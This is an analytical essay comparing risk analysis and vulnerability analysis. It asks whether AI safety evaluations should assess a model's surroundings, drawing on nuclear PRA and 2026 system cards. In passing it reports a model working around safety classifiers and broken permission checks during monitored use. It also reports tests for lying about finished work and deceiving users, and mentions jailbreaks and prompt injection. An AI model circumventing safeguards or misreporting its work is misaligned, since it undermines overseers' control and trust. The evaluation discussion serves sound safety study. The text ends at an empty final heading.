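# Risk analysis and vulnerability analysis: should AI safety evaluations assess a model's surroundings as well as the model?

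## What risk analysis and vulnerability analysis each examine

Risk analysis is the systematic study of what can go wrong in an activity or a system, how likely that is, and what harm would follow. Engineers practise it on reactors, chemical works and dams, and regulators use the results when they decide what to allow. Vulnerability analysis is a neighbouring practice, more common in emergency planning. The analyst takes some disturbance as given, such as a flood, a power cut or a cyberattack, and works out how badly it would affect a system and how well people could respond and recover. A system's vulnerability, in this sense, is how badly it is likely to fare if that disturbance comes. (Computer security specialists use the same word for a flaw in software, which is a different thing.)

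The relation between risk analysis and vulnerability analysis bears on a disagreement about how to test artificial intelligence. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, run model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing, apart from its real setting. Any harm from the model would fall on its surroundings, meaning the users, third parties, infrastructure and institutions it can affect once it is in use. Some people would keep evaluations focused on the model, while others would widen them to include the surroundings. A third group would have the developer assess the model and public bodies assess the surroundings. Safety engineers and emergency planners faced much the same choice decades earlier for factories and power stations, and they developed terms for it.

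### Where the analysis stops

In a 2004 Swedish report, *Modelling Society's Capacity to Manage Extraordinary Events*, Lövkvist-Andersen and colleagues describe classical risk analysis as dealing with the risks around a plant or other object, mostly the causes of accidents and their direct consequences for that object. Vulnerability analysis covers the consequences for the object and the primary and secondary consequences for its surroundings. It also covers ways to reduce those consequences and to manage the next incident better.

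For a fire at an electricity substation, a classical risk analyst would ask what could start it, how often that happens, and how much of the substation would burn. A vulnerability analyst would also ask how long the backup generator could run at a hospital the substation supplies, and where the patients would go when it stopped. If the hospital closed and patients missed treatment, that would be a secondary consequence, a harm that arises because a first harm disrupted something else. The generator and the ambulances that move patients are part of the town's coping capacity, the resources and systems that let people absorb an incident, respond to it and recover soon afterwards.

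Einarsson and Rausand (1998), in *An Approach to Vulnerability Analysis of Complex Industrial Systems*, distinguish the two kinds of analysis by the physical area and the period each covers. According to Husdal's review *Risk & Vulnerability* (2009), they argue that a risk analysis mostly covers accidents within the system's immediate physical boundaries and the chains of events that follow. It may include the barriers that prevent accidents, but it usually leaves out restoring and restarting the system. A vulnerability analysis covers the whole disruption, until the system reaches a new stable state. The longer that takes, the more vulnerable the system is.

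Einarsson and Rausand's list of threats is also longer. Besides technical failures and botched maintenance, it includes strikes, storms, the loss of water or telecommunications, sudden changes in the law, and products that competitors have overtaken. They also provide a worksheet for scoring the resulting scenarios.

This statement differs from the Swedish one, though, because Einarsson and Rausand ask whether the industrial system survives. A companion review of Asbjørnslett and Rausand's 1997 work, *Assess the vulnerability of your production system*, divides the two analyses more sharply. It assigns harm to people, the environment and property to risk analysis, and the survival of the system to vulnerability analysis. If a factory leaked solvent into a river but kept producing, the risk analyst would study the dead fish and the vulnerability analyst would have little to report. Under the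 Swedish division, the vulnerability analyst would examine the river.

So a call for "vulnerability analysis" of AI could mean either a study of whether an AI company's service can withstand a shock and recover, or a study of what happens to everybody else. The dispute over AI safety evaluations is about everybody else, so the Swedish sense fits it better. Einarsson and Rausand add that the study should continue until the situation is stable again, an idea that applies fairly easily to a town or a hospital.

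### Risk as a list of scenarios

These descriptions say roughly where each analysis tends to stop. For a definition of what the analyst is looking for, most of the field goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who proposed that risk is a "set of triplets". Each triplet answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? In symbols,

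R = { ⟨Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ⟩ }

where Sᵢ is a scenario, Lᵢ its likelihood and Xᵢ its consequences, and the index i runs over all the scenarios on the list.

*Risk and vulnerability analysis in society's proactive emergency management*, Hassel's (2010) doctoral thesis from Lund University, gives the fullest account of how vulnerability fits into this scheme. It defines a scenario as a path that the system takes through its possible states over time. In the "success scenario", S₀, everything goes to plan. A risk scenario is any path that departs from S₀ and ends in harm. The consequences Xᵢ can be a single number or several, such as separate counts of deaths and serious injuries.

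Hassel says the list of scenarios should be finite, the scenarios should not overlap, and together they should cover everything that can happen. Nobody can know that the last condition holds, so he treats it as an ideal, and the results of any analysis apply only to the scenarios the analyst thought of. Following Kaplan, he also insists that the list itself is the risk. Any single figure computed from it is a summary that leaves out some of the information in the list.

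Vulnerability needs only one change. The analyst fixes a disturbance, which Hassel calls a perturbation, and keeps only the scenarios in which it has occurred:

V = { ⟨Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ⟩ : Sᵢ ∈ Sₚ }

Here Sₚ is the set of all scenarios consistent with the disturbance p, and each likelihood is now conditional on p. The three questions become what can happen given this disturbance, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

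The wording of the disturbance then affects what the analyst has to examine. In Hassel's example, if the disturbance is "a hurricane", the wind speed is given and the analyst has to find out whether the levees hold. If it is "a hurricane that breaks the levees", their failure is also given, and the study no longer examines their strength. The same would apply to AI. An analyst who starts from "someone uses an AI model to attack a water utility" has to examine the utility's defences. One who starts from "an AI-assisted attack has stopped the pumps" assumes those defences have failed and studies the town instead.

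The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the field's professional body, gives the same conditional definition as one meaning of vulnerability: risk given that a source of risk has occurred. Hassel notes that people also use the word for a particular weak point, such as a pump with no spare. He calls these weak points critical components to keep the two meanings apart.

Aven (2011), in *On Some Recent Definitions and Analysis Frameworks for Risk, Vulnerability, and Resilience*, examined a framework in which risk involved probability but vulnerability was just a condition of the system. He found this inconsistent and argued for an alternative in which risk, vulnerability and resilience all include uncertainty. That seems right for the cases at issue here. Even when the attack on the utility is certain, its outcome is uncertain, because the one engineer who can run the pumps by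 hand may or may not be on duty that night.

Resilience, the third term in Aven's title, is the ability of a system to keep or restore its basic functions after a disturbance. The Society for Risk Analysis adds that the disturbance may be unknown. Vulnerability as Hassel defines it is different, because a vulnerability analysis cannot begin until somebody has named the disturbance. Hassel and Cedergren (2024) later discussed this weakness in their work on public bodies that provide vital services. When an event is unexpected, plans based on the scenarios may not fit, and the organisation has to improvise. Even a long list of scenarios gives only indirect evidence of how well it would improvise.

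### Two towns and one model

The Society for Risk Analysis lists several ways of turning the set of triplets into a figure. One of them separates the danger from the things it may strike:

expected loss = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × E(damage, given hazard and exposure)

P stands for probability and E for the expected, or average, value. The first factor is the chance that the dangerous event occurs. The second is the chance that the object lies in its path. The third, which the glossary calls a measure of vulnerability, is the average damage if both happen. If the hazard is expressed as a chance per year and the damage in euros, the result is in euros per year, the unit that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives for engineering risks of this kind.

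An example with invented numbers shows how much the later factors can matter. Two towns each face a 0.1 chance per year that someone will use a certain AI model to attack the local water utility. Exposure here means that the attacker can reach the control system. Town A's utility keeps its controls off the internet, except for one old connection, and the town can draw on a second reservoir. Town B's controls are on the internet, and it has no second reservoir.

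| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of exposure, given an attack | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average damage, given both | €0.5 million | €10 million |
| Expected yearly loss | €5,000 | €600,000 |

Town B's expected loss is 120 times town A's because it has six times the exposure and twenty times the damage. The AI model is the same in both towns, so testing it apart from its setting could not reveal this difference, which comes entirely from outside the model.

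The boundary of the study matters as well as its starting point. In the same invented example, suppose the utility itself bears €0.4 million of the damage in town A, in ruined pumps and overtime, and €1 million in town B. The rest is secondary damage, from closed schools and a hospital that has to move its patients. An analyst who counted only the utility's share would put the yearly losses at €4,000 in town A and €60,000 in town B. Town B's loss would then appear 15 times as large as town A's instead of 120 times, and nine-tenths of it would be left out.

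The factors can also be used to compare remedies. If the developer halves the chance of an attack by adding safeguards to the model, the two towns together save €302,500 a year. If town B cuts its exposure to town A's level, it alone saves €500,000 a year. Other numbers could reverse the order, and a safeguard on the model also protects every other town, including those nobody has studied. The example cannot settle which remedy is better in practice, but it shows that an estimate of the first factor alone is not enough to compare them.

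Now suppose that nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, as is usual with deliberate acts. Hassel gives terrorism as a case where a vulnerability analysis is a good place to start for this reason. If the true chance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the expected losses would fall to €50 and €6,000, but the ratio between them would still be 120 because the same chance applies to both towns. An official can therefore decide which town to help first without knowing the chance of an attack, but would need to know it to decide how much to spend.

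The formula assumes the hazard arrives from outside, as weather does. An attacker may instead pick town B because it is exposed, in which case the first two factors are no longer separate and it is wrong to assume the towns face equal hazards. An average can also hide how losses are spread over time. A town that loses €10 million in one bad year may be much worse off than one that loses €600,000 every year and budgets for it, though their losses could look alike when averaged over enough years. The Society for Risk Analysis warns that expected consequences are informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise", and that none of the measures it lists is the risk itself.

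### What nuclear engineers were already doing

If vulnerability is the set of triplets with one condition added, vulnerability analysis seems to be part of risk analysis rather than a rival to it. Hassel says that vulnerability is part of risk, so the difference would be one of emphasis. He quotes a 2007 paper by Aven, according to which a vulnerability analysis is part of the risk analysis, and people write "risk and vulnerability analysis" to show that they are paying particular attention to vulnerability. Hassel also reports that the Swedish civil contingencies agency uses the double phrase to put more weight on consequences, especially long-term ones, and on the capability to respond.

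The remaining, historical claim is that classical risk analysis examined only the object. Nuclear power is a good test of this because a reactor is a very clear example of a "plant" and the field has a long record of formal risk analysis.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of assessment. Level 1 begins with an event that challenges the plant, such as a burst pipe. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, and use fault trees to find out how each system might fail. They then add up the frequencies of all the branches that end with a damaged reactor core. In Level 2, they trace those accidents through the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactivity, to estimate how much escapes and how often. In Level 3, they trace the releases into the surrounding area to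 estimate radiation injuries, later cancers and contaminated land. These results depend on the wind and rain, how many people live nearby and how the evacuation goes. The National Academies describe the three levels as a plant model, a containment model and a site model.

Level 3 studies the surroundings and has the structure that Hassel describes. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes the output of each level as a "conditional input to the next". Level 3 on its own therefore takes a release of a certain size as given and works out what it would do to the people around the plant, which is a vulnerability analysis with the release as the disturbance. Multiplying those consequences by the frequencies from the earlier levels gives a risk analysis of the wide kind. The NRC adds that only Level 3 estimates the risk to the public, and that only Level 3 can show whether a plant meets the two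 health objectives in the commission's 1986 safety policy.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the physicist Norman Rasmussen directed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out from the beginning to estimate the risk to the public from reactor accidents. It had to rely on estimates because none of the about 50 commercial plants running in the United States had yet had an accident with a significant release. It estimated that a given person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. Its estimates of property damage included the cost of moving people away from contaminated areas, cleaning the land, and keeping radioactivity out of food and water. A separate appendix, the NRC's *Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences* (1975), covers only the consequences.

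Eighteen years before that, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had done a nearly pure vulnerability analysis, though they did not call it that. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Congress asked for the work while it was preparing a law on accident liability. The researchers assumed that a reactor had suddenly lost its coolant and that both the emergency cooling and the containment had failed. They estimated 3,400 deaths and seven billion dollars of property damage. To judge how likely such an accident was, the Atomic Energy Commission had little more than a poll of experts, who suggested about one in a million per reactor per year. The commission conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

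Multiplying the Brookhaven estimates of probability and deaths gives an average of 0.0034 deaths per reactor per year, which few people would find alarming. The estimated death toll of 3,400 alarmed people a good deal. Both figures come from the same estimates, and neither is obviously the right one to act on, because the average depends on a probability that its own sponsors distrusted and the death toll doesn't account for probability. The Reactor Safety Study complained that earlier studies had deliberately maximised the consequences and so led people to expect worse than was likely. Anyone who studies the consequences of a disturbance without estimating its likelihood risks misleading people in the same way.

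Nuclear risk analysis also examined emergency response early on. Sandia Laboratories (1978) used a modified version of the Reactor Safety Study's consequence model to evaluate three ways of protecting the public after a core melt: evacuation, sheltering indoors followed by relocation, and iodine tablets. The NRC reissued the report when the accident at Three Mile Island revived interest in the subject.

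### What is left of the contrast

At least one of the best-known branches of classical risk analysis has therefore looked beyond the plant fence, although analysts often stop there. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that risk can simply mean the probability that a system fails within a given time. An analyst who has found that probability, as in a Level 1 assessment, has finished a recognisable piece of work. Going further requires data on weather, population, land use and emergency plans, none of which the plant's own engineers control. When the NRC undertook a new Level 3 study of a site with two reactors, one of its stated aims was to learn whether further studies of this kind were technically feasible and what they would cost, which suggests that such studies were not routine.

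Even Level 3 does not answer some of the vulnerability analyst's questions. The consequences that the NRC gives as examples are injuries, deaths, cancers and economic costs. They do not include the failure of one service because another has failed, such as a hospital closing because it has no power. The model includes evacuation because it changes the dose people receive, and it includes recovery as the cost of relocation and decontamination. That cost does not show how long a district would take to reach a new stable state or what would hold it back, which is the question Einarsson and Rausand put at the centre of their analysis.

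The two remaining differences are choices an analyst makes about scope. The first is whether to examine only the object, to include the people it can injure directly, or to include secondary consequences as well. The second is whether to study how well response and recovery might go or to assume some level of them. The definition of risk is broad enough to include all of this, so it doesn't settle either choice. Readers therefore can't tell which harms an AI developer's evaluation covers from the label "risk assessment" or "vulnerability analysis", and have to look at what the evaluators tested.

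## What AI safety evaluations examine today

AI companies report their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic have direct access to it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

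Most of the safety tests in such a card check whether the model could do something dangerous, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether its safeguards hold.

AI safety evaluations compare a model's dangerous abilities with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks. A model reaches the first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use dangerous weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says this is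 hard to establish, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2. A model reaches another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress.

OpenAI divides the dangers in much the same way, with separate assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Some of the biology tests are still exploratory. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one, Bio-Probe, for which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental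 results from seven academics. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

In an alignment assessment, evaluators look for behaviour the developer did not intend, such as lying about finished work or getting round restrictions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than its earlier model Opus 5, and more willing to believe users who claimed an authorisation it could not check, but less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers similar tests, including whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about its code or a broken search tool, and how well overseers can monitor it.

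The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges with the model and block some of them. Anthropic tested whether Fable's classifiers caught the exchanges they should and how often they blocked harmless requests. It also looked for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and found no evidence of a critical one. Because Fable was better at hacking than earlier models, the company chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate work.

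### One system card, sorted

Sorted by what they examine, the main safety tests in Anthropic's September card look like this.

| What evaluators examine | Examples | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Virology tasks, RNA design, exploiting software flaws, most of the alignment assessment | Scores and behaviour on set tasks |
| The deployed system | Tests of classifiers, attacks through material the model reads, monitoring of use by Anthropic's staff | What the safeguards let through, and what the model does with real tools |
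| Users | Expert red teaming, a team exercise in biology | What people can produce with the model's help |
| Society | Simulated influence campaigns, the pace of Anthropic's own research | Effects on a simulated public, and on one company |

The first row has the most tests, in which evaluators give the model a task and score the result. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.221. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave the model RNA sequences with measured scores and had it predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. The model's predictions were better than the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic describes the RNA test as an early indicator,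 "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design new biological sequences.

Anthropic ran several of the biology tests on an earlier version of the model without safeguards to find out what it could do at its most dangerous, since refusals would have lowered the scores. That is a reasonable way to measure capability, but members of the public instead use a deployed system, meaning the model together with the software, tools, safeguards and organisation around it. The same model can behave differently there. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat service, claude.ai, safety instructions placed ahead of the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

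SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found a larger gap between model and deployed system when it tested an OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It compared versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. An evaluator would have needed to test both the finished product and the version without classifiers to find the weakness without overestimating what the public could get from the model.

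Anthropic also monitors Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic staff use it, which shows how the model behaves in real work rather than in a test. It found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, not pursuing a goal of its own.

### Tests with people in them

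In some tests, evaluators study a person and a model together. In expert red teaming, specialists try to produce something harmful with the model's help and then rate the result. Anthropic asked its experts to rate uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it, from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

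A separate exercise paired five biologists with experts in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists, and its only evidence of what the model added is the participants' opinion.

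Anthropic repeated the format for its November model with different scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these cards at length, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

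In these exercises, red teamers found that Mythos 5.1 offered overoptimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures. People who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while people who did not carried them forward. How dangerous the model is therefore depends partly on who is using it, which a single benchmark score can't show.

Tests on suicide and eating disorders belong mostly in the first row of the table, though they too sound like tests of users, because evaluators assess how the model handles a conversation and do not track whether anyone got better or worse. OpenAI's tests of mental health conversations for GPT-6 Astra used simulated users.

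Society is even harder to include in a test. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared to be so easy that it couldn't distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and the target audience was simulated. Simulated people may be more or less gullible than real ones, and the test provides no way to tell which.

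For AI research, Anthropic has better evidence because it can observe the effects on its own work. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its automated research tasks, so it did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on the model's performance in its researchers' daily work and on internal measures of the pace of AI progress. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of that pace.

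Mowshowitz disputes the equivalent conclusion for the November model. He cites a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three. Both sides are now arguing about what happened when people used the model rather than about a test score. Anthropic could collect that kind of evidence because it was studying itself, but it has no comparable view of a hospital or a water company.

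### How typical the pattern is

Researchers who surveyed AI evaluations more generally found a similar concentration on the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), reviewed the safety evaluations that existed at the time and described capability evaluation as the main approach. The paper proposed sorting evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers an AI system and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society and institutions.

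Their example is misinformation. Evaluators can test how often a system produces false statements, which is a matter of capability. Whether those statements mislead anybody depends on who reads them and on whether the application clearly labels text as machine-made. Any damage to trust in the news also depends on other factors, such as whether a country has fact-checkers and other authoritative sources of information. Emergency planners would call those institutions part of the society's coping capacity, so the third layer already includes some of what a vulnerability analyst would examine.

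The layers do not match the table's rows exactly. Weidinger and colleagues count filters as part of an AI system, so tests of the model and its safeguards both belong to the capability layer. They also warn that the boundaries between layers are gradual. For example, red teaming measures capability if the evaluator looks at what the model produced, but human interaction if the evaluator looks at how hard it was for the tester to get that output.

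Their survey describes the field in 2023. Anthropic's biology exercises belong at least partly to the human interaction layer, so a developer's evaluation can now go beyond the first layer. Anthropic's card still contains little testing of the third layer, and the closest tests use a simulated public or Anthropic's own laboratory.

A more recent survey, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), instead sorts audits of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, into two main groups. In one, auditors test a model's abilities or examine a single component, such as a safety filter, while leaving most of the rest unchanged. In the other, they test a finished application in its setting, through user studies or simulated tasks, but usually treat it as a black box, so they can see that something went wrong without knowing which part was responsible.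 Neumann and Singh want evaluators to also examine how the parts affect one another.

The survey is brief, by its own description, and gives no counts, so it shows what sorts of audit exist but not how common each is. SecureBio's comparison of safeguards is also a partial exception, since the testers changed one layer of protection at a time and observed how the others behaved, but all those layers belonged to OpenAI. If another company builds a customer service chatbot on the model, it adds its own instructions, databases and filters. An evaluator who tests the model before release never sees that combination.

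Neumann and Singh also mention research on the wider effects of AI, including its environmental impact, labour practices and implications for medicine and policing. Some of the work on particular sectors does not examine any specific system in use, so a health official could learn from it how AI might affect hospitals in general, but not how an upcoming release would affect a particular hospital.

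### Why a model is not like a plant

AI evaluators mostly measure the model, much as classical risk analysis in its narrow form measures the industrial plant. The two differ, however, in who gets hurt.

When someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, the model and its copies are unharmed, unlike a substation destroyed by fire or a reactor ruined by an accident. An analyst who studied only the direct consequences for the object, as in the Swedish description of classical risk analysis, would have almost nothing to record. Evaluators who test for misuse therefore have to assume from the beginning that the victims are outside the model. Anthropic's idea of harm includes the model's surroundings. The company defines CB-1 in terms of weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and names attacks on critical public infrastructure among the misuses that Fable's safeguards are meant to prevent.

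In a few cases, something does happen to the model. Somebody could steal it, and Anthropic lists security against theft among its protections. An attacker can also take control of what the model does by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. In both cases, most of the harm would fall on other people. The clearest exception is the card's chapter on model welfare, which is about damage to the model itself, though not the kind a plant engineer would look for. In it, Anthropic considers whether the model might be badly off and reports, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often than other recent models during the later stages of training.

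A plant also stays in one place, so an analyst doing a Level 3 study of a reactor can find out who lives nearby and which way the wind usually blows. A widely used AI model may run in a school, a bank and a criminal's flat at the same time, and its developer has limited knowledge of any of them. As Neumann and Singh point out, each company in the chain between the model and the user typically sees only the part it manages. This makes the surroundings harder to study, although an evaluator could still choose a few important settings, much as the analyst chooses a site.

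The results differ in form too. A Level 1 study of a reactor produces a frequency of core damage, which a second team can use to study the consequences. Model evaluations produce test scores, expert ratings and a judgement in words. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". It rates the risk from misaligned models "low", unchanged from its August risk report, which had raised the rating from "very low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. These judgements may be sensible, but a rating in words cannot be combined with a figure such as the number of patients in a hospital to calculate expected harm. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic usually decides well, but complains that it does not make clear what score would have changed its decision on biology.

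### What enters the threat models

These evaluations do consider the model's surroundings through the threat model, which is the evaluators' account of who might cause harm, how, and with what help. The most prominent part is the attacker's skill. The attacker is someone with a basic technical education under CB-1 and a well-funded team without a world-class specialist under CB-2. Both thresholds therefore depend on facts about people as well as about the model. If many more specialists were available for hire, a model that could replace one would make less difference.

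Evaluators also take into account the tools an attacker already has. On Anthropic's scale, a model scores 0 for uplift if it offers nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. In a test on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Anthropic would count the model's performance as notable only if it beat an existing program for analysing proteins. If free tools improve, the same answer from the same model could earn a lower score.

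Evaluations also cover defences outside the company, though less often. Firms that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio built a test of whether a model can design fragments that pass this screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. That is a fair reason, but the company will lose one of its few direct tests of a model against an outside defence.

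The threat models mostly stop at the point where the attack becomes possible. Anthropic's experts rate the feasibility of a plan from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry it out without significant changes. The scale doesn't measure how many people would fall ill, how soon doctors would notice, or whether hospitals would have enough beds. Evaluators assume the consequences would be catastrophic and test whether the model makes the attack easier. A vulnerability analyst does roughly the opposite, assuming that the attack happens and examining how severe the consequences would be.

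The same gap appears in cybersecurity. The card's capability tests measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws in software, including the Firefox browser. An official at a water utility would also want to know which of the utility's machines run the affected software, how quickly staff could repair them, and what would happen to the town while the pumps were off. The card's table of contents has no section on secondary consequences, emergency services or recovery. The card is only part of Anthropic's analysis, though. The company also publishes broader risk reports, with some material removed from the public version, that explain how its threat models and protections fit together.

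Developers plan for incidents, but mainly for the parts they control. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include a bounty programme and ways to respond rapidly when someone finds a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has sections on containing models during research, protecting against misuse after release, and incident response and disclosure. A company can block an account or strengthen a classifier within its own systems. Other people would have to restart the pumps and move the patients, and the evaluators do not test whether those people are ready.

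The crop exercise came closest to such a test. The teams planned a response to an engineered disease, which is the kind of work a country would have to do after an attack. But Anthropic used the results to judge whether generalists with a model could match specialists, because the same ability might help people develop a weapon. To learn whether a country could cope, an evaluator would also have to find out who would breed the resistant plants, how long that would take, and what people would eat in the meantime.

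## The case for keeping evaluations on the model

Someone can want evaluations to stay on the model and still think that surroundings such as reservoirs and hospitals matter. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies rely mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model, but they also call the number and means of malicious actors, and society's preparedness, crucial to the risk. Their argument is about what people can find out before a release and how far they can trust those findings.

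### What a developer can measure and change

A developer can retrain a model, add a classifier, restrict access or call off a release, but it can't build a second reservoir for a town. Tests of the model therefore give the developer findings it can act on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly argues that a developer's safeguards and testing determine how easily people can misuse its AI system for hacking or for making biological weapons. This account leaves out the water utility's old internet connection, and Amodei says in the same essay that the risks also depend on the societies that govern AI. Still, the argument is hard to fault as a description of what a developer can change.

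Another difficulty is that a general-purpose model, unlike a reactor, may be used in almost any setting. Koessler and colleagues discuss a common objection that compares such models to electricity, which has so many uses that no supplier could foresee all the consequences or be responsible for them. They call the concern valid but respond that evaluations can specify which effects count. For instance, a regulator might include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but exclude job losses caused by AI. The objection therefore supports limiting an evaluation's scope, but it doesn't show that the scope should be the model alone. An evaluator could study only one setting, such as water utilities.

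Capability is also easier to retest than risk. Evaluators can give the same tasks to every new version of a model, with and without safeguards, and an outside group can repeat the work, but nobody can rerun a year of cyberattacks. According to Koessler and colleagues, estimates of the harm AI might do to society have to rely on modelling and expert judgement because there is little data from past incidents. The worst events are rare, and some may be of a kind nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to arrive at a low estimate of risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the results of model evaluations are much less uncertain than estimates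 of risk, though this doesn't mean that the evaluations are precise.

The argument changes when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put safeguards on such models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The developer can't block accounts when something goes wrong in town B, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. It also doesn't know which towns the model will reach. The test before release therefore has to hold for any setting, which is a strong reason to concentrate on what the model can do.

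Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years, and says that testing before release should settle such questions. Testing could settle only half of this one, because evaluators can measure how much faster an attacker works with the model but can't learn from the model how long a country needs to make and distribute a vaccine.

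The remaining argument is that commitments tied to a model's capabilities are easier to enforce. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model has a certain capability, outsiders can ask whether the model has it and whether the safeguards are in place. A promise not to make society more fragile would be much harder to check. Legislators have sometimes preferred an even narrower measure. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers must then evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation a worse guide to risk than capability, but it is easy to measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds of catastrophic risk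 that trigger safeguards and disclosure.

There is some evidence that a capability threshold can bind a company. Anthropic (2026) reported in February, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that earlier versions had pushed it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but outsiders have tested the classifiers.

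### From a limit on risk to a test of capability

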